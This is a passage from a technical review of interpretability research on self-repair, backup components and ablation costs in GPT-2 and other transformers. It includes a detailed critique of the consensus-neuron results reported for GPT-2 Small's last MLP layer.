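Wang and colleagues found an early example in the heads GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification. Three "name mover" heads attend to the right name and raise its score. Eight "backup name movers" contribute much less until the name movers are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the change by projecting each head's output onto the difference between the two names' scores. In the intact model, the three name movers added 2.52 to this margin, the eight backups added 0.57, and the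 other 133 heads together subtracted 0.77. After the name movers were zero-ablated, the backups added 1.68 and the other heads added 0.39, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

The contribution of the eight named backups rose by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads by 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the recovery. Some of the rest probably comes from heads that had been lowering the right name's score. One of the two heads known to do this was repeatedly among the eight heads whose direct contributions changed most.

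The same experiment shows how far the single costs are from adding up. Here cost is the fall in the margin.

| Heads removed | Sum of single costs | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Treating each group as one component gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Saturation of the log loss can't explain this interaction, because the margin is measured before the softmax. If every head's contribution stayed fixed, the effects of ablation would add up almost exactly, as they roughly did for a random set of the same size.

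Interactions like these make single-component results hard to interpret. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard estimate of a component's effect mixes its own effect with its interactions. In the same GPT-2 circuit, components whose importance depends on the state of others looked either unimportant or more important than they were. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a larger discrepancy in transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences, where removing a group of redundant early-layer components together did 14 times the damage that their individual ablations predicted.

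#### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, on 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's top token when all later layers stay as they were. Its total effect is the change in that score when the layer is ablated and later layers are free to respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation might break later layers too.

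To see why, they resampled one attention layer's output and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. After they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed considerably more. Late MLP layers, which lowered the top token's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. These two responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

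Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so favor robustness.

Their two responses correspond to different reasons for a low ablation cost. In the first, a later component replaces the missing contribution. In the second, which they call erasure, a later component normally cancels the contribution and stops doing so once the contribution is removed. The opposing neurons A and B show the effect of erasure. When both simply fire on the same tokens, removing A costs 1.81 nats. If B instead sits in a later layer and fires only in response to A's output, removing A also stops B from firing, and the cost is zero.

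#### Partial repair on ordinary text

Both cases used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on general text, using a million tokens for many of their models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

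Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the later components overcorrected, so the right token's score rose after the ablation.

Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before the final matrix turns the residual stream into scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets scaled up. If $z$ is the right token's original score and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then with no other response the score changes by

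$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

Suppose the right token's score is 10, the head contributes 1 of it, and the head's output has length 1 while the rest of the stream has length 9. If the two point in the same direction, removing the head reduces the total length from 10 to 9. The formula gives 1.11 − 1.11 = 0, so the score recovers fully without any change in later components. If they are perpendicular, the length drops only from 9.06 to 9, and the score falls by 0.94.

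LayerNorm lowers a component's ablation cost when the component's output agrees with the sum of everything else in the residual stream. Two heads can be very similar to each other while both are perpendicular to that sum. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication because the ratios are so noisy. The size of the effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head mattered most, replacing its output with a resampled one shortened the stream on 91% of tokens, and replacing it with zeros shortened the stream on all of them.

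Individual neurons also contribute to the repair. In Llama-7B, the top repairing neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens tested. Many of the repairing neurons had been cancelling part of the head's output before it was ablated. Which neurons repaired the most also varied with the text. When Rushing and Nanda listed the top ten for each token for a head in a small Pythia model, no neuron made the list on more than 16% of tokens, so a fixed list of each head's backup neurons would miss most of the repair.

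Rushing and Nanda also doubt that backup heads are a separate kind of head. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names without any ablation. They also do so on the name task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it removes the signal that it still needs doing. This doesn't explain every head. For example, the model didn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token.

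### Searching for backups that single ablation misses

Single ablation can't find a backup that does nothing until another component fails. Gong and colleagues prove a stronger result by constructing a model with a backup that has no effect while the primary component is working, and another component that never has any effect. These two components have the same activations, gradients and single ablation cost of zero, so no score based on those quantities can distinguish them. Removing the primary component does distinguish them, because only the backup then has an effect.

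Their method, conditional co-ablation or CoAx, takes a set $S$ of components already known to matter and ablates every other component twice, once with $S$ intact and once with $S$ removed. If $z_M$ is the vector of token scores after ablating the set $M$, the score of a candidate $u$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the average over prompts of the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. When $S$ has one member, the change in $u$'s effect is the interaction between $u$ and that member, computed from token scores instead of loss. When $S$ is larger, the change also includes interactions among three or more components, and measuring it doesn't require testing every combination.

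The main test used GPT-2 Small on 96 name-completion prompts, repeated with four random seeds. $S$ was the three name movers, and the goal was to rank the eight known backups above the rest of the other 141 heads. Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. They also tried an agreement measure called co-activation, the correlation between the size of a head's output and the size of the name movers' outputs.

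| Ranking | AUC, all 141 heads | AUC, last three layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| Co-activation | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| CoAx | 0.941 | 0.909 |

Co-activation identified backup heads almost as well as CoAx without removing anything, but much of its success came from picking out late heads. All eight backups are in the last three layers, and when the ranking includes only heads in those layers, co-activation's performance drops much more than CoAx's.

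Several checks support the CoAx result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by ablating them. Using those sets as $S$ gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so CoAx doesn't pick out the backups whenever similarly important heads are ablated. With the name movers as $S$, holding LayerNorm's scaling fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't produce the signal. Replacing head outputs with their means instead of zeros also raised the AUC, to 0.974.

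The ranking is less accurate at the top than the AUC suggests. Only four of the eight backups are in the top eight, and six are in the top 20. Gong and colleagues also removed each method's top eight heads along with the name movers, and compared the resulting margin with the margin after removing the real backups. The average difference was 0.99 for CoAx, 1.24 for random heads and 1.79 for co-activation. CoAx's difference was the smallest, but it is still large compared with the intact margin of 2.57.

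Heads whose outputs rise and fall with the name movers' outputs nevertheless matter a lot once the name movers are removed, even if they aren't the backups. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held each method's top eight heads at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 1.97 for the co-activating heads, 0.90 for the CoAx heads, 0.57 for the real backups and 0.27 for random heads.

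Outside this circuit, there are no known backups to check CoAx scores against, so Gong and colleagues measured how much repair each head did after they removed each of four sets of heads, using three prompt formats per set. CoAx scores correlated positively with repair in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

They also tested eight other models on repeated random sequences. Models continue these sequences using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by each method, and compared the damage with that from ten random heads. CoAx's choices did more damage than random ones in all eight models, and co-activation's did in seven. CoAx's choices also did more damage than co-activation's in six models and more than single ablation's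 in five. Averaged over model families, CoAx's choices did 6.70 times the random damage, compared with 4.20 for single ablation and 2.63 for co-activation. But CoAx's average is raised by one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a ratio of 22.46, and an existing gradient method averaged slightly more, at 6.86.

### The same function from different neurons

A more basic problem than self-repair is that many sets of weights compute the same function, and the similarity between neurons can differ greatly among them. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work this out exactly for two-layer linear networks, which have no activation function. The hidden layer is $h = W_1 x$ and the output is $\hat y = W_2 h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden layer to $Qh$ but leaves every output the same.

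A small example shows how this affects ablation costs. Suppose a network receives two uncorrelated inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean zero and variance 1, and outputs both unchanged. In one version, its two hidden neurons are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Their correlation is 0, removing either gives a mean squared error of 1, and removing both gives 2. In another version, the neurons are $x_1$ and $x_1 + 0.1x_2$, and the network recovers $x_2$ as ten times their difference. Their correlation is now 0.995, but removing either gives an error of 101, while removing both still gives 2. The network needs both neurons even though they are nearly identical, because all its information about $x_2$ is in the small difference between them.

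Braun and colleagues describe all the weight settings that achieve the lowest possible error on a task. For most of these solutions, the task barely restricts which inputs have similar hidden representations. In one demonstration, they arranged the hidden representations of a set of items into the outline of an elephant without changing the network's outputs. Two networks with the same hidden layer can also compute different functions if their output weights differ.

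In two special kinds of solution, the data do determine how similarly the hidden layer represents each pair of inputs. One has the smallest total squared weights, and the other has the smallest combination of hidden activity and output weights. Even in these solutions, the hidden layer can be rotated arbitrarily, so individual neurons can still differ between networks. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights favours these solutions, while good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not.

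They then tested networks with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, on handwritten digits. Nobody has a full description of the solutions for such networks, but some edits are known to leave the function unchanged. One duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. Applying this edit to the lone neuron that adds 3 to the margin gives two neurons that add 1.5 each. The ablation cost of the pair is still 0.645, but the cost of removing just one falls to 0.153. Another edit inserts a neuron with any input weights and outgoing weights of zero. If its input weights are copied from an important neuron, the two fire identically, but the new one has an ablation cost of zero.

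Both edits also work on a transformer's neurons, because their outputs are summed into the residual stream, and on its heads if one copies or rescales $W_O$ to match. Rotating an MLP layer's neurons would change its output, because GELU acts on each neuron separately. But an attention head has no nonlinearity between $W_V$ and $W_O$, so that part of the head is a two-layer linear network. Multiplying $W_V$ by $Q$ and $W_O$ by $Q^{-1}$ changes every value vector but not the head's attention pattern or output. Comparing two heads' value vectors entry by entry therefore means very little, while comparing their attention patterns or outputs avoids this particular problem.

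These edits show what is possible, but training may rarely produce anything like them. Weight decay, for example, favours small weights, and in the linear case small weights are one of the conditions that tie the hidden layer to the task. The digit experiments also bear on why models might keep near-duplicate neurons. When Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights, networks with duplicated neurons degraded less than networks with other kinds of added neurons, because independent errors in the two copies partly averaged out. But they still degraded faster than the original networks.

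## Agreement among seven neurons in GPT-2 Small and the cost of removing their layer

Constructed networks can separate similarity from the effect of ablation, but the two may still be related in a trained model. The most detailed evidence that they are concerns individual tokens and comes from two single-author papers by Balogh on GPT-2 Small, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (March 2026) and *Darkness Visible* (April 2026). Balogh found that removing the model's last MLP layer (layer 11, counting from zero) hurts its next prediction more when fewer of the seven neurons he chose in that layer fire on the current token.

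The last layer is convenient for this experiment because no later attention or MLP layer can respond to its removal. The only self-repair left is the rescaling in the final LayerNorm. The layer's output at one token also can't affect predictions at other tokens, so the effects of removing it, measured in nats, add up across tokens.

### Choosing the neurons

Balogh wanted to know where the layer does something that a linear function couldn't. He recorded its input $x$ and output $y$ on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted the linear map that best predicts $y$ from $x$, and kept the remainder,

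$$\delta = y - (Wx + b).$$

The linear map reproduces the layer's output badly where the remainder $\delta$ is long. Balogh looked for the neurons whose firing rates differed most between the 25% of tokens with the shortest remainders and the 5% with the longest.

Seven of the top eight neurons fired on 75% to 99% of the nearly linear tokens but on only 16% to 26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Balogh calls them consensus neurons. The eighth, N2123, which he calls the exception handler, fired on 0.4% of the nearly linear tokens and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones. In his account, the seven fire by default on tokens where a linear step would be enough, and N2123 fires when they don't.

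He reports that N2123 is 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven neurons and describes this as a hard if/else rule, which overstates the result. His exclusivity score is one minus the Jaccard overlap and, like any raw overlap, isn't corrected for chance. N2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens and the consensus neuron N2 on 78.3%, so they would score 89.0% if they fired independently. They actually score 95.7%, and N2 still fires on about a third of the tokens where N2123 fires.

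The link between N2123 and the seven as a group is more impressive. N2123 fires on 94.7% of tokens at a consensus level of 0 of 7, and the rate falls steadily to 0.5% at 7 of 7. Balogh compared this with 1,000 random groups, each with seven neurons that fire on more than half of tokens and one that fires on 1% to 10%. The firing rate varied by 94.3 percentage points in the real group and by at most 53.5 in the random groups. Exclusivity was much less distinctive, since 220 of the random groups were more exclusive than the real one. In an untrained copy of GPT-2 Small, N2123 fired on about 78% of tokens regardless of the other seven neurons' activity.

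Neither control repeats the search that produced the eight neurons. Balogh picked them out of 3,072 because their firing shifts so much, but the random groups weren't selected this way. The untrained model kept the same neuron numbers, which pick out arbitrary neurons when the weights are random. The controls show that the pattern isn't a by-product of GELU or of firing rates, but not how good a group the same search would find elsewhere. They also didn't measure how much ablation harms the model, so another set of neurons might predict that harm just as well.

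Among these eight neurons, similarity in firing doesn't always match similarity in output direction. According to *Darkness Visible*, six of the seven consensus neurons have output directions with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.73, but N2600's is nearly perpendicular to the rest. N2123 tends to fire when the consensus neurons don't, yet its output direction has a cosine similarity of 0.838 with their average direction.

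### The cost at each consensus level

In the main experiment, Balogh set the layer's whole output to zero and grouped the resulting losses by consensus level. He reports perplexities, so the last two columns below convert his percentages into nats and show how much of the total increase in loss occurs at each level.

| Neurons firing | Tokens | Intact perplexity | Rise without the layer | Cost per token (nats) | Share of total cost |
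|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 11,351 | 5.4 | 43.3% | 0.360 | 5.2% |
| 1 of 7 | 19,110 | 7.3 | 32.6% | 0.282 | 6.9% |
| 2 of 7 | 19,121 | 12.2 | 31.6% | 0.275 | 6.7% |
| 3 of 7 | 26,169 | 20.3 | 26.7% | 0.237 | 7.9% |
| 4 of 7 | 52,994 | 19.5 | 19.1% | 0.175 | 11.9% |
| 5 of 7 | 95,194 | 39.1 | 17.6% | 0.162 | 19.8% |
| 6 of 7 | 145,927 | 49.3 | 14.7% | 0.137 | 25.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 129,358 | 39.5 | 10.1% | 0.096 | 15.9% |

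Weighted by the number of tokens, the costs average 0.156 nats, which matches the 16.9% rise that Balogh reports for all 499,224 tokens together.

The damage from removing the layer falls with each step up in consensus, and is 3.7 times as large per token when none of the seven neurons fire as when all seven do. But tokens where none fire are rare and account for only about 5% of the total damage. Nearly three quarters of all tokens have at least five of the neurons firing, and 61% of the damage occurs on these tokens, where Balogh's account says the layer is least needed.

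"Consensus" is also a slightly odd name for the number of neurons that fire, because the seven neurons agree as much at 0 of 7, when all are silent, as they do at 7 of 7. If agreement means that the neurons are in the same state, it is lowest at 3 and 4 of 7. Regrouping the table this way gives an average cost of 0.195 nats when the neurons split four to three, 0.181 at five to two, 0.154 at six to one and 0.117 when all seven match. More agreement still goes with a lower cost, but the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest falls from 3.7 to 1.7. The pattern holds only because the neurons all fire much more often than they are all silent, and the cost is highest when they are all silent.

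These are averages over thousands of tokens, and the cost at any single token can be very different. The KL divergence between the predictions with and without the layer, which averages about 0.23, gives a rough estimate of how different. For small changes, KL divergence is about half the variance of the change in log probability, so the cost at individual tokens should have a standard deviation of around 0.7 nats. The averages in the table have a standard deviation of only 0.06. On these figures, the consensus level would account for a little under 1% of the variance in cost. Much of the rest depends on which word comes next, which no measure taken inside the layer could predict, so the low figure is not a serious fault in the measure. But the consensus level is still a poor guide to whether a particular prediction needs the layer.

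### Why the layer can look harmful

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh concludes that the layer makes predictions worse at high consensus levels. He measured how much the layer changes the probability of the correct next token. On average, it adds 0.187 at a consensus level of 0 of 7 and 0.014 at 4 of 7, but it subtracts 0.004 at 5 of 7 and 0.020 at 7 of 7. All of the confidence intervals exclude zero. He suggests skipping the layer on tokens at full consensus, which he expects to save computation and improve predictions.

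But removing the layer at 7 of 7 agreement raises perplexity by 10.1%, so the layer helps by the measure the model was trained on. This is the same conflict as in the earlier example with one easy token and one hard one. Other measures give mixed results. At 7 of 7, the layer moves the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, which raises accuracy by about five percentage points. But the March experiment found that the layer worsens the correct token's average rank by 4.9 places.

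Independent work on the same layer suggests a likely mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues had described "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but hardly favour any token over another. Raising the activation of one made the LayerNorm scale much larger and the predictions more spread out. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions barely affect the final matrix's output, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so LayerNorm scales all the token scores down and the model becomes less confident.

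They tested this by replacing one neuron's activation with its mean, first with LayerNorm free to respond and then with its scale held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer, holding the scale fixed made no significant difference to the effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, including N2123, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm and confirmed that these neurons are inactive in the resulting models.

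Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of N2378, another of the six, at its mean. They found that the neuron normally raises the loss slightly on correct predictions but prevents large spikes when the model is confidently wrong. A layer that hedges like this would lower the mean probability of the correct token on text the model predicts well, while still improving the log loss. Hedging is consistent with the discrepancy at 7 of 7, but nobody has tested whether it accounts for all of it.

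Balogh leaves the overall effect of skipping the layer at full consensus to future work, but his March table gives a good estimate. Full consensus (7 of 7) occurs on 25.9% of tokens, and loss on them would rise by an average of 0.096 nats. Across all tokens, average loss would therefore rise by 0.025 nats and perplexity by about 2.5%. The April paper defines full consensus more loosely, which would change the figure somewhat, but there is no sign of the improvement he expects.

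A milder version of his claim fits the data. If the intact model's probabilities were exactly right, removing the layer would on average raise the loss by the KL divergence between the intact and ablated predictions. At 0 of 7, the divergence is 0.414 and the loss rises by 0.360, or 87% as much. At 7 of 7, the divergence is 0.212 and the loss rises by 0.096, or 45% as much. (This assumes that Balogh computed the divergence from the intact predictions, which he doesn't specify.) So at full consensus the layer still changes the predictions about half as much as it does at 0 of 7, but the change lowers the loss by less relative to its size.

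### Other explanations for the gradient

Part of the link between consensus and the damage from removing the layer comes from how Balogh chose the neurons. He selected them because they are inactive where the remainder $\delta$ is long, and a long remainder usually comes with a long output. Zeroing a long output disturbs the residual stream more than zeroing a short one, so it was to be expected that removing the layer would change more at tokens with low consensus. The selection didn't guarantee that these changes would be for the worse, since a layer can write large vectors that are useless or harmful. The ablation shows that the large outputs help where the seven neurons are inactive.

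Output length alone might predict the damage from removing the layer as well as the seven neurons do. The average length of the layer's output falls from 194 at 0 of 7 to 70 at 7 of 7, and it ranks the eight levels in the same order as the damage does. The damage per unit of length stays between 0.0014 and 0.0023 nats. Measuring length requires neither a search for special neurons nor any ablation. In Balogh's trials, ten of the 1,000 random groups separated long outputs from short ones better than the chosen neurons did. Length is an imperfect predictor, though, because entropy neurons write long vectors that barely affect the scores directly. Comparing tokens whose outputs have the same length would show whether the consensus level still predicts the damage, but Balogh doesn't report such a comparison.

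He also removed more than he selected for. The remainder $\delta$ measures how badly a linear map imitates the layer, but the ablation removes the linear part too, along with anything the layer writes on every token. The prediction at a token may depend on the layer's output without depending on its nonlinearity. One could test whether the seven neurons mark tokens for which a linear step is enough by replacing the layer with its best linear fit and measuring how much the predictions worsen at each consensus level. If the idea is right, they should worsen very little at 7 of 7.

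In Balogh's table, removing the layer hurts predictions most for tokens at 0 of 7, which are also the easy ones, with a perplexity of 5.4 compared with 39.5 at 7 of 7. Saturation should make removal hurt predictions less on easy tokens, so it can't explain the gradient. If anything, it makes the gradient look smaller than it is.

Token identity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Suppose that certain tokens, such as line breaks, have very regular continuations that the last layer supplies, and that the seven neurons are inactive on them. The consensus level would then predict how much removing the layer harms the model's predictions only because it indicates which token the model has just read, and a list of tokens would predict the harm just as well. One test is whether the harm still varies with the consensus level among occurrences of the same token. Balogh says in the April paper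 that the pattern holds after controlling for frequency, but his evidence is that the model's confidence before the layer acts rises with the consensus level. That doesn't show whether the harm follows the same pattern among equally frequent tokens.

Results from GPT-2 Medium give some evidence against a simple list of tokens. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced MLP layers with linear fits and measured the extra loss at individual tokens. He first thought that function words needed the nonlinearity and content words didn't, but withdrew that explanation when it failed on new text. At layer 12, he identified 221 tokens with a high average extra loss. Of the 149 that also appeared in his sample of other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still had a high extra loss there, and 40 had a lower loss with the linear fit. Across all of those he could compare, the extra losses in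 the two samples had a correlation of 0.041. In fiction, the correlation was −0.062.

This is weaker support than it seems, because it comes from a different model and a different intervention, and because a predictor that is weak for individual tokens can still produce a clear gradient in averages. Thirteen features of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained only 0.8% of the variance in cost at the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. By the rough estimate above, the consensus level explains about the same amount in GPT-2 Small.

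Balogh presents one more result as evidence that on/off firing decides where the layer matters. He trained a classifier to pick out the quarter of tokens with the most nonlinear outputs, using only whether each of eight neurons fired. It was right 79.2% of the time, against 78.8% with the exact activations. But always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, so even the exact activations added only 3.8 percentage points, which is partly why reducing them to on and off made little difference. Also, only one of the classifier's eight neurons, N2600, is among the seven, and the classifier predicted nonlinearity, not how much removing the layer hurts performance.

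These results don't show that the individual neurons are important. Zeroing N2123 has a negligible effect at every consensus level, and forcing it on where all seven neurons fire has no measurable effect either. Balogh therefore treats N2123 as an indicator that tracks the agreement without affecting the prediction. That is a reasonable reading, but N2123 is an entropy neuron, and any harm it does to good predictions may cancel its benefit to bad ones in the average. Neither paper reports ablating the seven neurons on their own, so it remains unknown how much the model needs them, even though their agreement helps predict how much it needs the layer at a given token.

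### Two definitions of firing

*Darkness Visible* takes the seven neurons from the earlier paper and uses the same kind of text, but it defines firing differently, and the two papers contradict each other on some basic facts. Its results therefore don't clearly confirm the gradient a second time.

| | March paper | April paper |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron fires if | its GELU output is above 0.1 | the absolute value of its output is above 0.1 |
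| N2123 fires on | 11.3% of tokens | 70.9% of tokens |
| N2123's output is above 1.0 on | 6.2% of tokens | 11.3% of tokens |
| Tokens at 0 of 7 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Tokens at 7 of 7 | 25.9% | 38.1% |
| Typical tokens at 0 of 7 | function words such as "a" and "the" | paragraph breaks and rare word pieces |
| The layer starts to lower mean probability between | 3 and 4 of 7 | 4 and 5 of 7 |

With the absolute value, a neuron also counts as firing when its input is between about −1.5 and −0.25, where GELU dips below −0.1. Many neurons that count as silent in the March paper therefore count as firing in the April paper. Tokens on which none of the seven neurons fire become about 20 times rarer, and the April estimate for that level uses only 206 tokens.

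The change of rule doesn't explain all the differences between the papers. With a cutoff of 1.0, taking the absolute value makes no difference, because GELU never falls below about −0.17, yet the papers give firing rates of 6.2% and 11.3% for the same neuron. The April paper also says that most of N2123's activity clusters around 0.3. An absolute value of 0.3 can only come from a positive output, so those tokens should have counted as firing under the March rule, and N2123 should have fired far more often than 11.3% of the time. Unless the 0.3 refers to something other than the neuron's output, at least one of the descriptions is wrong.

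Their accounts of the tokens at 0 of 7 conflict too. In March, Balogh says perplexity is low there because these are function words with highly predictable successors. In April, function words and punctuation dominate at 7 of 7 instead, and the tokens at 0 of 7 are the ones where the model is least confident before the layer acts, with an average probability of 0.057 for its top guess. These can't be the same tokens, because the March perplexity is 7.7 and the April tokens must have a perplexity of at least 17.5 without the layer. That minimum follows because the correct token's probability is never higher than the top guess's, and perplexity is never lower than one divided by the mean probability of the correct token.

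The April paper also says that Balogh originally identified the seven neurons by three criteria, one of which is firing on more than 75% of tokens. The March paper describes no such criterion. By its counts, N2600 fires on 57% of tokens, N1831 on 69% and N2361 on 72%, so three of the seven would have failed that criterion.

The gradient seems fairly robust to the cutoff. In March, Balogh tried five cutoffs from 0.01 to 1.0, and the firing rate of N2123 fell steadily with the consensus level at each one, by 96 percentage points at the lowest cutoff and 23 at the highest. He doesn't report the ablation costs at other cutoffs. The crossover, the level at which the layer appears to turn harmful, is less secure because it depends on the definition of firing as well as the choice of metric. The April paper says its crossover matches the earlier analysis, but in March the layer already lowers the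 mean probability at 4 of 7.

### Other layers and larger models

In the March survey, Balogh looked for similar groups in all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Outside layer 11, he found three consensus neurons each in layers 8 and 10, one each in layers 0 and 7, and none in the other layers. He interprets this as a structure that develops with depth. The average length of the nonlinear remainder also grows, from 8 in layer 1 to 44 in layer 11. But he reports ablation results by consensus level only for layer 11, so the survey doesn't show whether firing predicts how much removing any other layer would hurt performance.

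The April paper makes a stronger claim, that only the last layer has legible structure. Balogh searched every layer automatically for neurons that fire together, and the highest Jaccard overlap he found outside layer 11 was 0.384. He already knew of a group in layer 11 with overlaps of up to 0.998, but the highest overlap the automatic search found in that layer was 0.123. Because the search missed this known group, its failure to find similar groups in other layers is weak evidence that they have none.

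The tests on larger models have a similar flaw. Balogh used the same neuron numbers in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, but the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 2123 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 2123 in another. He acknowledges this in an appendix and leaves the search for each model's own neurons to future work. In GPT-2 Medium, he also tested a layer halfway through the network. He reports that the pattern doesn't replicate cleanly in the two larger models. In layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium, N2123 fired on about 2% of tokens whatever the consensus level, and the layer's output had nearly the same length throughout. In the last layer of GPT-2 Large, the output grew slightly longer as more of the seven neurons fired, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2 Small. Eight randomly chosen neurons would give about the same results, so these tests aren't evidence for or against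 a similar group in the larger models.

Balogh suggests that the pattern may result from limited capacity. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, against 4,096 in GPT-2 Medium and 5,120 in GPT-2 Large, and a narrow layer might have to rely on sharp on/off switching where a wider one could use something smoother. He calls this the most important alternative explanation and proposes testing it on even narrower models and on larger ones after pruning. The idea is sensible, but nobody has yet established that the pattern is absent from wider models.

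In April Balogh made a different prediction, that deeper models have the same structure in their final layer, because that layer is the last chance to adjust the model's prediction. Stolfo and colleagues found some indirect support for this. Several larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, have entropy neurons in their final layers, so neurons that write as N2123 does aren't unique to GPT-2 Small. That doesn't show that any group of neurons in those layers tracks how much the model needs the layer. When Balogh replaced the last layer of GPT-2 Medium with a linear fit, perplexity rose by 12.3%, far more than for any other layer after the first. In GPT-2 Large, however, the largest increase was 3.7%, from replacing layer 31 (the last is layer 35). If structure of this kind appears where a model relies most on nonlinearity, the final layer of GPT-2 Large isn't the obvious place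 to look for it.

Balogh lists the prediction as untested. No independent group appears to have repeated the ablation by consensus level in GPT-2 Small or any other model.

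## Groups of neurons that fire together within one model

The consensus level compares tokens. To answer the component question, one has to score the neurons themselves, remove them and see whether the scores predicted the damage. Researchers tried this on image classifiers before they tried it on transformers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues scored each unit by its class selectivity,

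$$\frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class of images that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation on the other classes. A unit that responds only to dogs scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to everything scores 0. Selective units are easy to interpret, so it was natural to assume that a network relies on them. But when Morcos and colleagues ablated units, selectivity proved a poor guide to how much performance suffered.

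Selectivity is closely related to agreement, though not the same, since two units that respond only to dogs also fire on the same images. Neither kind of score measures how a unit's output affects the rest of the network. Later studies of transformers have tried scores that do, and some of these are much better at predicting how much ablating a unit hurts performance.

### Three tiers in GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer

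In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh took the 11.3% of tokens on which N2123's output is above 1.0 and sorted 20 neurons, including N2123, into three tiers by how often they fire on those tokens. He then zeroed each tier and measured perplexity over 204,800 tokens.

| Tier | Neurons | Firing rate | Pairwise Jaccard overlap | Share of output norm | Change in perplexity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
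| Core | 5 | 90–100% | 0.91 to 0.998 | 54% | +0.2% (+0.1 to +0.4) |
| Differentiators | 10 | 35–88% | 0.15 to 0.89 | 23% | +1.3% (+0.9 to +1.7) |
| Specialists | 5 | 14–37% | below 0.15 | 4% | −0.3% (−0.6 to −0.1) |
| All three | 20 | | | | +2.1% (+1.6 to +2.5) |

The Core neurons fire almost in unison and account for more than half of the layer's output by length on those tokens, yet removing them barely worsens the model's performance. Removing the Specialists, which overlap least, slightly improved perplexity. Three groups are too few to establish a trend, and among these three the harm from removal neither rises nor falls consistently with overlap.

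Balogh calls the Differentiators six times as important as the Core, but there are twice as many of them. Per neuron, removing the Differentiators raises the loss by about 0.0013 nats and removing the Core raises it by about 0.0004, so the difference is about threefold. Neither tier has a control group of random neurons matched for number and firing rate.

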